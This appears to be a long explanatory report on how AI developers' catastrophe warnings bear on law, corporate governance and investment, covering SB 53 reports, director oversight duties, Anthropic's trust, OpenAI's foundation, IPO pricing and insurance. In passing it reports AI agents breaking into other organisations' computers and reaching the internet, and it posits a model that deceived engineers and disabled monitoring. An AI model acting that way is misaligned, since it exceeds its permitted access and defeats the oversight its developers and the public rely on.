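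The Federal Trade Commission could make a safety promise much more binding than it is now. It often settles deception cases with an order that requires the company to keep its promises, and it can seek large penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy practices in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the order. If Anthropic or OpenAI accepted an order to follow its safety framework, it could no longer weaken the parts covered by the order whenever it liked.

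The commission can also act against unfair practices, even if a developer has never promised anything or warned anyone about its models. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and that the benefits don't outweigh it.

### Safety reports and investor filings

The new laws also require companies to create records that investors can compare with what the companies tell them. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) argue in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that a company whose records conflict could face claims under both AI laws and securities or consumer law. All three are partners at the law firm Cooley, which advises companies on such disputes.

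Their main example is the suit that investors brought against Cruise and General Motors in December 2023 over an accident and the claims about "Level 4 autonomy". That October, one of Cruise's self-driving cars had hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to give regulators a full account. In March 2025 a federal court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the differences large enough for investors to proceed with claims that Cruise had knowingly or recklessly misled them.

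An incident report under SB 53 could play the same role. Suppose a developer reports to California that a model deceived its engineers and disabled their monitoring, and then tells investors it has had no serious safety problems. The report is confidential, but the attorney general would have a copy, and investors might obtain one through a lawsuit. Pao and colleagues also point to a new Connecticut law that requires large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' concerns about catastrophic risk. Investors could use those summaries to argue that executives knew their public statements were too optimistic.

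Companies can also contradict themselves by accident. A developer's safety report might say that its incident-reporting process covers one family of models, while its chief executive tells investors that the process covers everything built on the company's models. Pao and colleagues advise companies to be careful with words such as "all" and "fully", and to use the same definitions everywhere. They also recommend plain, non-technical language in public statements, which courts are less likely to measure against a legal definition. This advice is sensible for avoiding lawsuits, but it may make the statements harder for investors to check.

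Some apparent contradictions between a company's investor warnings and its risk assessments come from differences in meaning. When Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic" risks, it used the word in its ordinary sense. A risk assessment under SB 53 covers only the kinds of catastrophe the law defines, and usually concerns a particular model. So Anthropic could truthfully report that a new model poses little catastrophic risk in the legal sense while warning investors about AI in general.

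The August safety report and the November prospectus are closer to a real conflict, because both concern the acceleration of AI research at Anthropic and the prospectus is more worrying. Investors who bought shares after November 10 would struggle to claim that Anthropic had hidden the acceleration from them, but California's attorney general could cite the prospectus as evidence that the August report was too reassuring. If a company instead gave investors a milder account than it gave the state, the investors would have the stronger claim.

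## What must directors do when their company calls its product dangerous?

Shareholders can sue a company's directors as well as the company. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties even though both companies are based in San Francisco. Directors must make an honest effort to learn about a product's dangers and must respond to what they learn, but they don't have to make the product safe.

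### The duty of oversight

The duty comes from *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million to settle charges that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders claimed that the directors should have noticed. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders no money, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches them. He called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

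Delaware's Supreme Court explained in 2006 that directors can break the duty by never trying to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. In both cases, they break the duty only if they acted in bad faith. Directors who try to do the job but do it badly have not broken the duty, and most claims fail for that reason.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Listeria bacteria in its products had killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold and laid off more than a third of its staff. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that its managers followed the federal rules, but the court thought that food safety was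 "mission critical" for such a company, so the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors did not regularly discuss it. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors waited more than three weeks to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. In 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery let the claim proceed, treating the first crash as a red flag, a sign of trouble that directors may not ignore. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Neither Boeing's directors nor Blue Bell's went to trial, so no court found that they had acted in bad faith.

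### Does a company's warning make the claim easier?

A shareholder suing Anthropic's directors would argue that catastrophic risk is as central to Anthropic's business as the risk of listeria was to Blue Bell's. The directors could hardly deny this after signing a prospectus that warns of it. But she would barely need the warning. Blue Bell had never warned customers that its ice cream could be deadly, and the court still inferred the importance of food safety from the nature of the business.

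She would then have to show that the directors made no real effort to monitor the risk, which is much harder. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, reports that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If the committee meets regularly and staff report to it, a claim like the one against Blue Bell would probably fail, even if the committee overlooked something important.

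The directors of SolarWinds, the hacked software company, won on similar grounds in 2022. The judge accepted that security was critical to its business, and shareholders alleged that the full board never discussed it in the 26 months before the attack came to light. But the board had assigned oversight of security to two committees. The judge thought the committees' reporting to the board was poor but did not infer bad faith.

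He also noted that the directors had not let SolarWinds break the law. Delaware courts apply the oversight duty much more readily to lawbreaking than to business risks that turn out badly. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of trouble in the mortgage market. Building a dangerous model is not in itself illegal, but California now requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Directors who knew that their company was disregarding its framework would therefore be knowingly letting it break the law. Evidence of that would help a shareholder's lawsuit more than any number of warnings about extinction.

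Incidents make better red flags than general warnings do. A director can learn what has gone wrong at Anthropic, and how to fix it, from a report that Claude has broken into three organisations during tests, but not from Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction. Anthropic responded to its incidents by restricting its models' access to the internet, and OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, so it would be hard to argue that either board ignored them. The claim would be stronger if a similar incident happened after the directors had read about the first and done nothing.

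It would be harder to hold OpenAI's directors liable for the signals the company missed in May 2026. If nobody told the directors that an agent had reached the internet, they did not consciously ignore it. A shareholder could argue that a sound reporting system would have informed them, but one missed report doesn't prove that they made no effort to create such a system. Executives may be easier to hold liable. In a 2023 case about harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags within their own areas. An executive in charge of safety who in bad faith kept the May signals from the board could therefore be liable.

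Shareholders usually build these cases from board minutes, which Delaware law lets them request before they sue. Any damages go to the company, not to the patient in the hospital attack, because the claim is that the directors harmed the company.

### What changes in a public benefit corporation?

Anthropic's charter states that its public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires the directors to balance this purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. An attack would affect a hospital patient, but the directors owe her no enforceable duty as a result.

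Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. In a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $30 billion, so the $2 million alternative lets an ordinary pension fund sue. A *Caremark* claim has no such threshold, and someone with a single share can bring one.

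The directors would still have strong protection. A court must accept the balance they struck if they were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would have approved it. Suppose Anthropic's board delays a model for six months and the share price falls by a fifth. Shareholders would probably lose a suit over the delay. If the board instead releases the model on time and a criminal uses it to attack hospitals, a suit over the release would probably fail too. A company's warnings matter most in deciding whether its directors were informed. If directors told investors that a model could cause a catastrophe and then approved its release without looking at the test results, they could not easily claim to have weighed the danger.

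The status therefore lets directors be careful but does little to make them careful. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adds that directors may not need the status to do this, because courts already defer to directors of ordinary companies who consider the interests of people other than shareholders. Alphabet's board, for example, could also delay a dangerous model and would probably win if shareholders sued.

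### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic went further than the statute and divided control of the company among several classes of shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out their voting rights:

| Shares | Held by | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no vote on most other matters |
| Class F | The seven co-founders, through a company they own | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
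| Class A | Public investors and others | One vote per share on general matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*. The founders normally choose the other three through their single share, and they keep 50.1% of the general vote however many shares the public buys. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that 50.1%, so four people can control the outcome. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

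The founders can lose control of Anthropic. If the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so an outsider could not replace all the directors at once.

Popular AI reports that Anthropic's prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust also can't dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. But it can replace its four directors with people who would, since a majority of the board can remove a chief executive. The trust also has a right to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but this right doesn't let it block them.

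The trust's influence depends on whether it fills its seats, and with whom. When it appointed Narasimhan in April 2026, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. Five weeks later one of them, Jay Kreps, left the board. In August, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, found the board evenly split and could see no timetable for replacing Kreps. He counted three trustees, although Anthropic designed the trust to have five. They were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy expert, and Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was one of the first trustees, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

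### Who can change the trust?

In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said the trustees could amend it by agreement with the board or the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

The public prospectus helped outsiders see who might use this power. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concludes from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust can restrain Amodei only while his co-founders or enough of Anthropic's staff support it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

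The employees' role may be less self-interested than it sounds. According to Mowshowitz, their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity. Someone who has promised to give her shares away has less to gain personally from a reckless release, but she may still want the share price to rise so that her charities receive more.

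It is also unclear who would sue the trustees for being too lenient. Anthropic's lawyers have explained that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust. *Amoral Drift* points out that stockholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would have little reason to sue trustees who allow something profitable but unsafe.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation, but a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. Its powers rest partly on conditions that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Both attorneys general supervise charities and could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring.

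Under OpenAI's agreement with California, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, add that OpenAI's directors must disregard investors' interests entirely when they decide safety and security matters. Anthropic's directors only have to balance those interests against others. California's attorney general can also enforce the agreement against OpenAI.

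The foundation might not use its powers, because most of its directors also sit on the commercial board and would often be overseeing their own decisions. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board, and Christiano attends that board's meetings only as a non-voting observer.

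The agreement might also change. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to modify it if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares. OpenAI would need their consent, whereas Anthropic can amend its trust without any public official's approval.

### Can guardians do too much?

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, call people like Anthropic's trustees and the foundation's directors "self-appointed mission guardians". Guardians can sacrifice investors' profits for a mission, but investors did not choose them, and nobody can pay them according to how well they serve humanity. Fried and Reiter share critics' usual worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure, but argue that guardians may also act so drastically that they harm both investors and the mission.

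The main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed that independent directors could protect the brand's social mission. Unilever and the directors settled their disagreements privately for about two decades. In July 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold Unilever securities in response, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, although the directors had wanted those sales to stop.

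Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman. More than 90% of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board. Several safety-minded researchers later left the company and started competitors, so Fried and Reiter think the board may have made OpenAI less safe.

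Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust and remove its directors, a power they call a "kill switch". It should deter trustees from acting rashly, though Fried and Reiter admit that it also makes trustees more likely to do too little.

Two failures are not much evidence, and OpenAI's is ambiguous. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted the firing. If so, the episode shows how badly a board can handle a dispute with its chief executive, but is little evidence of what happens when a board delays a dangerous model. Ben & Jerry's directors were not trying to prevent a disaster either. The paper discloses that Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes it discusses.

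Fried and Reiter wrote in May, before Anthropic's prospectus became public, and saw the kill switch as protection for investors. But if the founders' 50.1% counts towards the supermajority, outside investors can't end the trust without them, and the switch protects the founders at least as much as the investors.

The paper also makes a case for regulators, since guardians at one or two companies may do little good if unrestrained rivals take up the opportunities those companies refuse. For example, Anthropic and its trustees could delay a model, but they couldn't stop another developer from releasing a similar one.

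### Employees, suppliers and amoral drift

*Amoral Drift* takes the more common view that guardians will be too weak. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to mean that a company gradually abandons its social aims under market pressure. In their account, a small shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell to a buyer who plans to pollute, because her few shares won't decide the outcome. Directors who fear a takeover therefore pollute before a buyer can, to keep the share price up.

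Anthropic and OpenAI tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power. According to the Harvard chapter, they left too much power with "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers whom the company badly needs and who also profit when it grows. In 2023 OpenAI's staff owned equity and Microsoft supplied its computing, and together they could undo a decision that the board had the legal right to make.

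Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to this argument. Google and Amazon are suppliers whose shares carry no votes, but Anthropic still depends on them. Cloud marketplaces run by partners such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft bring in about 48% of its revenue, according to International Business Times.

But employees don't always push for speed. Jacob Coxon and Hubinger both came to fear Anthropic's models while working on them, and a company that ignored such people might struggle to keep them. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 without provoking anything like the revolt of 2023. Staff may be much more willing to accept a pause that their own managers order and explain than a board's unexplained dismissal of the chief executive.

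### Should every developer have a safety committee?

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), law professors Jennifer Fan and Xuan-Thao Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board safety committee. They studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and concluded that the companies' unusual structures were full of conflicts. A required committee would not depend on founders inventing a good structure themselves.

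The idea has a precedent in the audit committees that US law requires at listed companies. It would change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety committees. It could matter more elsewhere, but only if the law covered established companies such as Google and Meta as well as startups.

A committee would create minutes, which shareholders could use to show what the directors knew. But it might also make the directors harder to sue, because a board with a working committee has clearly made some effort. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring the committee, for instance, to see test results before each release and to speak to safety staff without executives in the room. They could also require some members to understand AI safety, which a general duty of oversight does not require.

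### Who could order a pause?

If Anthropic's safety staff thought a new model was too dangerous to release and Amodei disagreed, the board could overrule him because it supervises management. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to leave such a decision to the board. The directors might learn of the disagreement only if someone told them.

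The trust has less direct control over the decision. If its four directors refused to stop the release, it could replace them, but the release might happen before it could find and appoint new ones. If the trust did force a pause, the founders and employees could in principle override it.

OpenAI's arrangements are clearer. An internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. The foundation's safety committee can then halt the release, but only if it learns what the staff know, and a sign like the one in May might never reach it. Halting the release might also come too late if a model causes harm during training, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

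Both companies could make a pause easier to trust by deciding in advance who can end it. OpenAI ended its September pause on its own judgement. A board could require its safety committee to approve any restart after seeing the evidence, and have outside evaluators report directly to the committee.

The directors would also have to consider the cost. Anthropic has told investors that pursuing its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, so shareholders could not claim they were never warned. But much of its spending on computing is fixed by contracts it cannot cancel, and it must keep paying "regardless of actual usage", even when its models are not running.

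## How should investors weigh the warnings?

Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly, less than four weeks after its public filing warned them of existential risks to humanity. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but set the price at $83 on November 18, 2026, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range* (Compton, 2026). It also sold about 980 million shares instead of 825 million, raising a record $81.3 billion. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 the next day and slipped to about $107 by midday.

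A share price reflects what shareholders expect to gain or lose, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The price therefore does not show whether investors had read the warnings and judged the danger small.

### A 1% chance of catastrophe

At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may have to issue later, according to The Tech Portal. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $50 trillion of damage and makes its shares worthless. The expected loss is $15 billion a year for shareholders and $500 billion a year for society. The probability and the damage are invented, but shareholders would bear only a small part of the loss in any disaster whose damage far exceeded the company's value.

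Shareholders bear so little of the damage because of limited liability, the rule that they don't have to pay a company's debts themselves. Someone who owned $10,000 of the shares can lose only that $10,000, but without the rule she might owe her portion of the damage, about $333,000. The victims could sue the company, but it would run out of money long before it had paid them all.

Better disclosure would not solve this problem, because disclosure helps people avoid bad investments, and a company can be very dangerous to the public without being a bad investment. Suppose the company could eliminate the risk by spending $100 billion a year on safeguards and slower releases. That would be a bargain for society. But shareholders who knew the exact odds and cared only about their returns would refuse, because the spending would spare them an expected loss of only $15 billion.

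Shareholders have better incentives when an accident is small enough for the company to pay for. If the damage came to $200 billion and the victims could prove their case, shareholders would bear nearly all of it through the fall in the company's value. A warning about accidents of that size gives them a selfish reason to demand safeguards.

Investors would also care about a 1% yearly chance of losing everything. Suppose they want a return of 9% a year from a company that pays out all its profits, and they expect those profits to grow by 5% a year indefinitely. They should pay about 25 times next year's profit, because 1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05) = 25. A 1% yearly chance of ruin has roughly the same effect as raising the return they need by one percentage point, so they should pay only 1 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05 + 0.01), or 20 times the profit, which is a fifth less.

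Investors may have taken a fifth off Anthropic's price for this reason, but nobody could tell from the price alone, because investors disagree so much about the company's ordinary business. The Tech Portal reports that Morningstar valued the shares at $92, while Melius Research expected them to reach $155 within two years. In October the research firm New Constructs said the whole company might be worth as little as $144 billion, about a tenth of its later value at the offering price. An investor who feared a catastrophe but expected enormous profits could have been as willing to pay $83 as one who ignored the warnings.

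Few buyers would have paid that price if they thought Anthropic would probably ruin its shareholders within a year or two while the rest of the economy carried on. But they could have paid it while expecting human extinction, which would also destroy the value of anything else they could have bought. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that rating doesn't rule out an expectation of extinction either.

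On the day Anthropic priced its IPO, critics asked prospective buyers to think about more than their returns, as Combs (2026) describes in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, and a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". An investor who agreed could refuse to buy, but that would do little to protect her family, because someone else would buy the shares instead. Investors had asked for several times as many shares as were on offer, according to CNA's *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at $83 a share, source says*.

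### Pension funds own the rest of the economy too

A pension fund that owns a small part of almost every listed company has much more to lose. Suppose it owns 0.1% of every listed company, including the dangerous one, and the disaster would take $20 trillion off the value of the others. The fund would lose $1.5 billion on the dangerous company and $20 billion on the rest, so its expected loss is $215 million a year. Its share of the $100 billion spent on safeguards would be $100 million a year. The fund should therefore support the safeguards, even though an investor who owned only the dangerous company should oppose them.

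The fund's interests still differ from the public's. Its portfolio bears less than half of the $50 trillion of damage. The fund would also profit if AI made other companies more productive, so slower AI development could cost it money. And if it owns shares in several developers, it gains little from a precaution that merely moves the danger from Anthropic to a competitor.

Selling its Anthropic shares would hardly protect such a fund. If an attack shut down hospitals and banks, selling beforehand would cut the fund's loss in the example only from $21.5 billion to $20 billion.

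Many funds will have to own AI companies' shares whether they want them or not. New York City's pension funds held $330 billion at the end of August, with only about $7 million in Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*. But the city tracks the Russell 3000, a broad index of US companies, so its funds would automatically buy Anthropic's shares once the company joined the index. In May, ten state attorneys general warned the SEC that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of shares in OpenAI, which was planning to list. Their letter, covered in Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026), was mainly about Sam Altman's personal investments, not catastrophic risk.

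Mark Levine, the city comptroller who oversees New York's funds, wrote to Anthropic in October, asking it to postpone its offering until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. He cited Dario Amodei's own call for caution, arguing that prudence about "the pace of the frontier" should extend to "the timing of an IPO". CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO* reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about the letter. The company published its prospectus 11 days later. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, also asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks leading the offering, to postpone it. On November 10 the group published a letter urging prospective investors to be cautious.

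Postponing the listing might not have made anyone safer. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could have kept training models without selling shares to the public. If it had postponed in mid-October, its risk factors might also have stayed confidential. Still, investors have more influence before a listing, when the company wants their money, than afterwards, when the founders can outvote them.

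Six state financial officers made a more practical request, for models of delays lasting 6, 12 and 24 months. All six had also signed *State Officials’ Letter to Asset Managers* (Cohen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a letter to Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock. The signatories argued that a pension fund's duty to its members requires it to oversee the companies it owns. They thought it unreasonable to stop owners "whose portfolios span the entire economy" from engaging with the largest companies. They were writing about risks such as climate change, but the argument applies at least as well to an AI disaster that would damage the whole portfolio.

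### What would a delay cost?

Anthropic has about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments and may have to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review (2026). The $895 billion in commitments runs until 2045, with only $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share, Topping SpaceX*.

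One of the largest contracts is with SpaceX's AI division. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing is available, probably from December 2026.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what the officers asked about. Suppose Anthropic delays its next models but keeps selling the current ones, so its revenue stays at the third-quarter level of about $17 billion. Suppose that without the delay, revenue would have grown by 20% a quarter, less than half its third-quarter growth.

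| Length of delay | Payments to SpaceX's AI division | Revenue lost through the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $19 billion | $11 billion |
| 12 months | $37 billion | $41 billion |
| 24 months | $74 billion | $200 billion |

Adding the two columns would overstate the cost of a delay, because Anthropic must pay for the computing either way and could use the machines in the meantime to serve customers or test its models. The cost of the delay is the lost revenue, which rises much faster than the length of the delay because growth compounds.

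The table may understate that cost, since customers could leave for a competitor's newer model. They would have less reason to leave if every leading developer paused at once. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason, as well as a safety one, to prefer an industry-wide agreement, and thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the company won't slow down alone.

Anthropic can afford a short delay. It had $131.8 billion at the end of September, received about $79.4 billion from the new shares, and was raising another $26 billion by selling shares privately to technology companies. That comes to about $237 billion before fees and the autumn's spending, more than three times what it owes within 12 months. The remaining $826 billion or so is due later, under contracts Anthropic signed expecting to become a much bigger company. After a two-year delay, it might struggle to pay.

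In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an adviser on AI standards suggests that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The model would show which bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to its cash and its staff's pay. The 90-day delay is only a stress test, but a board that runs it will learn whether it can use its power to pause without causing a financial crisis. The company can then keep more cash in reserve or sign more flexible contracts.

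### What does an insurer's refusal show?

Insurance could in principle give investors an outside estimate of the danger. If an insurer charged $10 million a year to cover a $1 billion loss, it would presumably think the yearly chance of paying the full amount was below 1%. But Anthropic has told investors that it might not get some AI cover "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", National Law Review reports. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

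OpenAI had already faced this problem. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI*. That is less than SpaceX later set aside for possible litigation losses. OpenAI was considering self-insuring by reserving some of its investors' money to pay claims. Self-insurance gives victims a better chance of being paid, but shareholders still bear the loss and no outsider has to price the risk.

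Insurers can refuse to cover a danger even if they don't think it is likely. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims, costing $100 million, and will very rarely get more than 130. Now suppose all 10,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, and a single flaw would hit them all. There is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 10,000 claims. The average cost is still $100 million, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion at once.

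Insurers also need past losses to estimate future ones, and AI has few. Nuclear power once presented both difficulties, since insurers had little experience of reactors and the worst accident could have bankrupted them. Private insurers offered only modest cover, though they did not necessarily expect reactors to fail often. In 1957 the US Congress limited the liability of nuclear plants and promised government money beyond that cover.

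Many insurers are trying to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure people or damage property, in insurers' filings across 49 states by mid-2026. The number may exaggerate the change, because insurers have so far used relatively few AI exclusions. But the wording can be very broad. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output could leave a company without cover even when AI played only a small part in an accident.

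Specialised AI insurance also has gaps. Some policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. A business that uses Claude might have trouble with the second kind of policy, since Anthropic admits that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

National Law Review expects AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Insurers first covered hacking by accident, under policies that didn't mention it. They then excluded it, and eventually sold separate policies for it. Insurance against faulty AI agents that make unauthorised payments could well develop the same way. Insurance against a catastrophe is less likely to, because a new type of policy doesn't create the money to pay a $50 trillion claim.

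An insurer's refusal is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it means that the developer would have to pay for one itself until its money ran out, and that victims would bear the remaining losses. Investors should want to know why the insurer refused. They would learn little about Anthropic in particular from an insurer that turned away every AI developer, but it would be much worse news if the insurer had inspected Anthropic's safeguards and refused because they were poor.

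### What an investor can check

Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. The length of the list is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and investors have to sort it themselves. For the ordinary business risks, they can check much of what matters in the accounts or ask the company:

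- Do customers stay, and does each sale become more profitable? An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* estimated Anthropic's margins at 44% and thought they would have to reach 70% to justify a value of $2 trillion, which the company passed on its first day of trading.
- Can it meet the payments due over the next two years if growth slows?
- Which losses involving AI do its insurance policies exclude, and how much has it set aside to pay for them?

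An investor can't look up the probability of a catastrophe, but she can find out how well a company has prepared to prevent one:

- Who can stop a release, and who can overrule them? Sharma explains that under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other developers' models being dangerous anyway.
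- Has the board seen a costed plan for a delay, and what happens to an executive who bypasses a safeguard?
- How much does the company spend on safety? Anthropic gave no figure in the September draft of its prospectus.
- Can outside evaluators examine its models and incidents and publish what they find, including anything that contradicts the company's own account?

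## How much do the warnings prove?

An investor who can't measure the chance of a catastrophe might still reason that the people who build AI know it best and sound frightened. If they really are frightened, that is some evidence of danger. But some critics think the warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the models are, and others think companies use them to obtain rules that hold back competitors.

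Knowing why AI executives warn of catastrophe would only show whether they believe their warnings. It wouldn't show whether the warnings are true, because executives can sincerely fear something that never happens, and a warning written to sell software can turn out to be correct.

### Belief, marketing or regulation

If the warnings are sincere, we would expect people to repeat them even when it is inconvenient, and those who have left the industry to say much the same as those who still work in it. Both happened in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned and left AI altogether, and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. State of AI found it implausible that this was a stunt to promote the listing, because no bank selling a company's shares wants the company's head of alignment science to announce that there is no plan. That argument is good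 for Coxon and Hubinger but weaker for Dario Amodei, who chose when to publish his essays and what to put in them.

A company that used danger as advertising would emphasise its models' power, place the disaster in the future and keep quiet about faults in what it sells today. Critics accused OpenAI of using danger as advertising in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. OpenAI released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that by late 2025 some people in Silicon Valley were accusing Amodei of exaggerating the risks to help Anthropic's business. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also offered a commercial explanation for the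 call for a slowdown, suggesting that a race costing billions may not be the best sales pitch.

The theory that the warnings are marketing does not easily explain the incident reports of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both described how their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The break-ins show skill, but reading about them would hardly reassure a bank considering giving those agents access to its systems.

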